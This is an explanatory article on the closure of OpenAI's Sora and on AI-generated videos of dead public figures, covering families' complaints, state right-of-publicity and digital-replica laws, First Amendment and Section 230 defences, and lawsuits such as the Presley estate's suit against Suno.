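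The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI set 24 September as the closing date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* invited users to export their videos, after which the company would permanently delete the data associated with their use of Sora. This would remove any remaining King clips from OpenAI's servers, but not the copies that users had saved or posted elsewhere.

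Later in 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company had a plan to bring Sora back. If it does, King, Inc. and other estates will need to find out whether the exclusions OpenAI granted still apply, because OpenAI did not say in its October 2025 statements how long an exclusion would last.

### After Dolly Parton's death

The country singer Dolly Parton died on 25 August 2026, aged 80, four months after the Sora app closed. Two days later, Mashable found YouTube videos with fabricated thumbnails of her in a hospital gown with tubes taped to her face. YouTube was featuring them in its sections for rising videos, and most carried an AI disclosure label, according to SmarterArticles' *Dolly Parton and the Tribute Flood* (2026). Fake songs and videos also circulated among the tributes. Gizmodo's *Dolly Parton's Sister Asks People to Stop Posting AI Slop* notes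 that Parton said in 2023 that she hoped nobody could ever replicate her.

Dolly Parton's sister Stella complained on Instagram on 4 September about the amount of AI material, which she found "challenging" to ignore (Patton, 2026, *Dolly Parton's Sister Says 'Fake AI Garbage' Has Been Challenging to Ignore*). She also described "incredible pressure and insensitivity from strangers" (Sugg, *Dolly Parton’s sister slams AI and ‘snarky’ tributes following singer’s death*).

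Nothing in these reports connects the fakes to Sora. An exclusion agreed with OpenAI would not have covered images and songs made with other companies' tools, or stopped YouTube from featuring the videos. Even if every company had offered the same opt-out, the family might not have been able to use it in time. The hospital images appeared within two days of Parton's death, when a family is arranging a funeral and may not yet know who can act for the estate. To cover those days, the companies would have had to protect the newly dead without waiting for a request.

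## What US law gave the estates

OpenAI offered its opt-out voluntarily, so a family's bargaining position depended partly on what it could have demanded in court. In October 2025, families' legal rights varied widely. Whoever controlled Robin Williams's and George Carlin's likenesses probably had a claim under a nine-month-old California rule. King's estate held a right that Georgia's highest court had recognised in a case about him, though that right applies more clearly to merchandise than to free videos. Malcolm X's family had no such right under the law of New York, where he lived.

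### Defamation and publicity

Defamation law protects the reputations of living people, so US courts generally don't let relatives sue over a false statement about someone who has died, however cruel. Relatives can sue if a video also defames them, but a video of Malcolm X making crude jokes isn't about his daughter Ilyasah Shabazz.

Families therefore turn to the right of publicity. *ML King, Jr. Center v. Am. Heritage Prod* (Hill, 1982), the Georgia judgment on King's image, defined it as a famous person's exclusive right to control how their name and likeness are used. A federal court first recognised it in 1953, in a dispute between chewing-gum companies over photographs of baseball players. Because courts treat the right as property, heirs can inherit it. But it protects the commercial value of a famous person's likeness and does not compensate relatives for their grief. In Georgia,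 the damages for using a public figure's likeness equal what the use was worth to the user.

### Why the home state matters

Congress has not created a general right of publicity, so each state has its own rule. The right lasts 70 years after death in California, 40 in New York and 20 in Virginia. In Tennessee it lasts ten years and then continues, potentially forever, as long as someone keeps exploiting the persona, according to Fish & Richardson's *New York passes post mortem right of publicity law*.

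Courts often apply the law of the state where the person had their permanent home, or domicile, at death. Marilyn Monroe died in California, but a federal appeals court held in 2012 that her domicile was New York, as her estate had earlier told the tax authorities. New York then recognised no right of publicity after death, so her heirs had little legal basis for acting against the journalist who used Sora to make a video of her on a dragon.

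Domicile doesn't always determine whether a state's law applies. Indiana's statute, for example, covers uses within the state wherever the person lived, but it is aimed at commercial uses and exempts much entertainment.

### Georgia and the plastic busts

In late 1980, James Bolen advertised plastic busts of King in *Ebony* magazine for $29.95 each. The King Center had refused to endorse them, and its board did not accept the 90 cents a bust that Bolen set aside for it. The Center, King's widow and Motown Records sued on 31 December. Bolen had sold about 200 busts by the time the trial court issued a preliminary injunction. A federal appeals court asked the Georgia Supreme Court whether King had a right of publicity and whether it had survived his death.

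The Georgia court answered yes to both questions. It also rejected the argument that King had lost the right by never selling his image. Hill reasoned that a minister may avoid commercial deals because they would damage his ministry, and that it would be perverse to let strangers profit from that restraint. The ruling covers public figures who are not public officials, so it would not obviously protect a dead president. This limit probably explains why Bernice King pointed out in October 2025 that her father had never held elected office.

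According to the reference site Right of Publicity Roadmap, Georgia had no statute establishing the right, so the 1982 ruling and later cases define it. The ruling set no expiry date.

The court defined the wrong as using someone's likeness "for the financial gain of the appropriator", which creates a difficulty for King, Inc. because a user who posts a free clip for laughs gains no money. OpenAI is a more plausible defendant, since it ran Sora as a business and videos of famous people drew users to it. OpenAI could reply that it gained from a general video tool and not from King in particular.

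A later Georgia case helps the estate a little. *Hustler* magazine published nude photographs of Nancy Benoit, a professional wrestler whose husband had murdered her. Benoit's mother sued, but the trial judge dismissed her claim, reasoning that the pictures were not "a mere commercial benefit" to the publisher. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Georgia, revived the claim in 2009. So the right can cover published images as well as busts and mugs, at least when the publisher sells them.

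King, Inc. also held copyright in King's speeches, a protection most families could not use in the same way. In the bust case, the trial court had already barred Bolen from using excerpts from those speeches. A Sora clip that reproduced much of "I Have a Dream" might infringe the estate's copyright even if nobody profited, but a clip in which King made only monkey noises would not.

### California's rule on replicas

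California's general rule, section 3344.1 of its Civil Code, covers the use of a dead person's name, voice or likeness on goods or in advertising, but exempts films and other entertainment. Heirs therefore had little power over a film-maker who recreated a dead actor. A California Assembly analysis gave the example of James Dean, whom producers cast as a digital replica in 2019, 64 years after he died.

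The legislature responded with AB 1836, in force since 1 January 2025, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. The amended section, which Counsel Stack reproduces as it stood in June 2026, makes anyone liable who "produces, distributes, or makes available" a digital replica of a dead personality in an expressive audiovisual work without consent. The replica must be highly realistic and readily identifiable. The rule doesn't require an advertisement or a sale, so on its face it covers a free Sora clip. An early draft covered only replicas related to the work the person did while alive, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *California Considers a Digital Replica Law for the Dead*. The enacted version has no such limit, so a comedian's heirs can object to a clip of him wrestling as well as one of him telling jokes.

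The minimum award is $10,000, or the actual damages if they are higher. If courts counted each clip separately, the minimum for a thousand clips would be $10 million, but the section doesn't specify how to count them.

Heirs face several obstacles. They can't recover damages for any use before they registered their claim with California's Secretary of State. The losing side pays the winner's legal fees, which would make many families hesitate to sue OpenAI under a new rule. An older subdivision also limits liability to acts in California and to uses "on or in products, merchandise, goods, or services" or in selling them. Read literally, the second limit could exclude the free clips that AB 1836 seems to cover. A court would probably avoid a reading that left the new rule with so little effect, or decide that a Sora video is a use in a service, but OpenAI's lawyers would surely raise the point.

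### New York's cut-off

New York had no right of publicity for the dead until 2021, and its law applies only to people who died on or after 29 May of that year. Tyler Ochoa, a law professor, considers this the law's most important limit, though it appears in a section that was never added to the code. In *New York's New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*, he writes that the heirs of anyone who died earlier are "simply out of luck". He thinks the cut-off helped win the film industry's acceptance, and he disclosed that he had signed statements prepared by the industry's trade association opposing earlier versions of the bill.

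The replica rule in force in October 2025 was narrow even for people who had died recently. It protected performers only if they were recreated as a fictional character in a "scripted audiovisual work" or in a live musical performance, and the public was likely to think the use was authorised. A producer could avoid liability with a conspicuous disclaimer in the credits. Sora's watermark would not have qualified, because it identified the tool but did not disclose that the estate had not consented. The rule also exempted replicas of performers as themselves, and most of the clips that upset families were of this kind.

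### Four families in October 2025

The table applies these rules to a free clip that advertises nothing.

| Person | Home state and year of death | Does a right survive? | Who holds it | Does it cover the clip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Luther King Jr. | Georgia, 1968 | Yes, with no fixed term | King, Inc. | Probably not against the user; arguable against OpenAI |
| Robin Williams | California, 2014 | Yes, until 2084 | Reportedly a charity, the Windfall Foundation | Probably, unless an exemption applies |
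| Malcolm X | New York, 1965 | No | Nobody | No |
| George Carlin | Probably California, 2008 | Yes, until 2078 | His estate | Probably, unless an exemption applies |

In 2015, The Hollywood Reporter, citing Robin Williams's trust, reported that he had left the rights in his name, signature, photograph and likeness to the Windfall Foundation and restricted their exploitation for 25 years after his death, until August 2039. The restriction limits what the foundation may license, but third parties have to comply only with the statute. If the foundation still holds the rights, the foundation, rather than Zelda Williams, would have to sue.

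In January 2024, Carlin's estate sued the makers of an hour-long comedy special, released free on YouTube, that used an AI imitation of his voice to tell new jokes. The makers settled within months and agreed to take the special down. The settlement came before AB 1836 took effect, and it meant that no judge ruled on whether the special had broken California law.

A claim by Malcolm X's daughters would fail in New York because he died 56 years before the law's cut-off. Even without the cut-off, the 40-year term of protection would have ended in 2005. King and Malcolm X were assassinated three years apart, and users made similar clips of them. The difference in their families' rights comes almost entirely from where the two men lived.

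### Parody, biography and the First Amendment

OpenAI could raise the First Amendment as a defence in a lawsuit, because a court that ordered damages would be using state power against speech.

California built some of that protection into the replica rule, which exempts comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. The clip of Albert Einstein pricing a designer handbag would probably qualify. A video of Robin Williams chatting on a park bench is harder to defend as satire. OpenAI or the user might instead rely on the exemption for showing people as themselves in a "historical or biographical manner", which allows some fiction. That exemption does not apply if the maker intends to pass the work off as an authentic recording and succeeds. Sora's visible watermark would help the defence, and a user who removed it would be in a much weaker position.

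California's courts also have their own constitutional test, from *Comedy III v. Saderup*, a 2001 case that Right of Publicity Roadmap lists among the state's leading decisions. An artist sold T-shirts with his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, who were all dead. The court asked whether he had added enough creative material to transform the likeness into something more than an imitation. It decided that he had not, despite his skill, because the shirts' value came mainly from the Stooges' fame.

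The test would give mixed results for Sora clips. A clip of Stephen Hawking in a wrestling ring puts him in a setting nobody associates with him, but it reproduces his likeness literally. In a 2011 case about a video game, a California appeals court ruled against the publisher because realistic avatars of the band No Doubt did what the band was famous for, performing songs. By that reasoning, a clip of Carlin doing stand-up is more open to a legal claim than one of Hawking fighting. This is odd, since most people would find the Hawking clip more insulting, but the test was designed to protect creativity from claims over commercial value, and an insulting clip can be very creative.

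Older cases favour fiction about the dead. Hill cited a decision that the First Amendment protected a novel and film that invented an explanation for Agatha Christie's eleven-day disappearance. In a 2016 case similar to King's, the Eleventh Circuit rejected a claim over Rosa Parks's image against the retailer Target, which had sold items about her life. The court found that the free speech guarantee in Michigan's constitution protected the items, according to Harvard Law School's *Eleventh Circuit rejects publicity rights claim for Rosa Parks*. The works in both cases told stories about real people, but viewers learn nothing about King from a racist clip of him. Neither case involved a machine that could produce a convincing film of the person on request.

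### Who made the video?

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It would probably protect TikTok or X against most claims over Sora clips that users posted there. OpenAI's protection is much less certain, because the law counts anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of that information.

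A Sora user might type one sentence and leave the model to write the dialogue, imitate the voice and draw every frame. OpenAI then seems to have at least partly created the video, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court argument that AI-generated content might fall outside Section 230's protection. OpenAI's best reply is that the user supplied whatever made the clip unlawful. That argument is stronger when the user typed out a racist speech for King than when the user asked for "a funny video of Robin Williams" and left the rest to the model.

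A second way around Section 230 is its exception for intellectual property claims, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether the exception covers rights under state law. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, has held that it covers only federal intellectual property. The Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania, allowed a television presenter's state-law publicity claim against Facebook in 2021. An estate suing OpenAI in San Francisco would therefore need to win the argument about who made the video.

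CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, raised the same uncertainty when California was drafting AB 1836. It objected that the developer of a model, the company that deploys it and the user might each be responsible, depending on the circumstances. The objection is fair for a company that only licenses a model to others, but OpenAI developed Sora, deployed it and ran the feed that showed people the results.

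### Should heirs have this power?

The Georgia court reasoned mainly that letting the right pass to heirs encourages effort, by making fame more valuable, and denies strangers a windfall. The first reason is weak for King, because the prospect of his children licensing his likeness surely did not motivate his civil rights work. In a 1980 case about statuettes of Elvis Presley, a federal court had already argued that recognising the right during life may inspire people, but that making it inheritable adds little incentive.

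The windfall argument is better. If somebody is going to make money from King's face, his family has a stronger moral claim to that money than Bolen or OpenAI. But because this argument is about profit, it applies much less to a free clip.

Critics of heirs' control worry that it limits the public's access to history. Bloomgarden (2013) argued that King's heirs had seemed more interested in profits than in spreading his image and ideas, and that their publicity rights had become a formidable barrier. Justice Weltner had warned of this in 1982, in a separate opinion in the bust case. He asked whether a child who won $25 for a bust of King at a school art fair would have to account to the estate, and whether a newspaper that printed a picture of the bust would too. He thought "financial gain" was an unworkable test because almost all serious writing and art involves money in some way.

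Weltner would still have let the Center sue, because he thought Bolen's alleged conduct was unconscionable. His approach suits the Sora clips fairly well, because a judge could condemn a clip with monkey noises and allow a classroom film. But users wouldn't know in advance what was lawful, and judges would have to decide which jokes were unconscionable.

Heirs may also use their control in ways the dead person would have hated, such as licensing a replica for advertisements. Williams's trust partly avoids this problem because he made the decision himself. Few people who died before 2020 could have known to leave instructions about AI video.

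### New laws since October 2025

New York changed its replica rule two months after the King pause. The amendments took effect when Governor Kathy Hochul signed them on 11 December 2025, according to the law firm MSK. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) removed the disclaimer defence and extended the rule from scripted fiction to audiovisual works and sound recordings generally. A person who uses a replica is liable only if they know that it is a replica and that the rights holder has not authorised it. Services that display such works can lose an exemption if they receive a good-faith notice from the rights holder and don't remove the work as soon as feasible.

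This gives some estates a legal basis for requests like those OpenAI had invited voluntarily. The current version, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F*, still exempts parody, satire and commentary. The amendments did not change the 2021 cut-off, so they did not help Malcolm X's family.

California passed another replica law, SB 1111, on 30 September 2026. It adds digital replicas to the state's publicity rule for living people but doesn't amend the separate rule for the dead (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1111*, 2026).

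The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress that has not become law, would create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness. The version introduced in 2025 would have let the right last ten years after death, renewable up to a total of 70 years if the rights holder kept using the likeness publicly. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the 2026 bill unanimously on 18 June (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026)). A few senators had First Amendment concerns but expected to resolve them before a full Senate vote (Law360, *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*). On 30 September, Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass the bill on the Senate floor, but Senator Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, blocked it (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026)).

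### The Presley lawsuit

No estate appears to have sued OpenAI over Sora. Cameo, a company that sells personalised celebrity videos, filed the best-known lawsuit about the app's features, over its trademark.

The nearest comparison is a lawsuit that the companies controlling Elvis Presley's rights filed on 6 November 2026 against Suno, whose AI model generates songs (Henderson, 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*). They sued in a federal court in California but relied on the ELVIS Act, a 2024 law from Tennessee, where Presley lived. They submitted nearly 50 recordings that they say infringe his likeness or their copyrights, and they want Suno to destroy unauthorised copies, including those in its datasets. Suno replied that it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names.

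The Presley companies have advantages that most families lack: a home state with a strong statute, valuable copyrights and the money to sue. But if the court decides whether a company is liable for generating a dead singer's voice when a user wrote the prompt, the ruling will also matter to the estates of people depicted in Sora videos.
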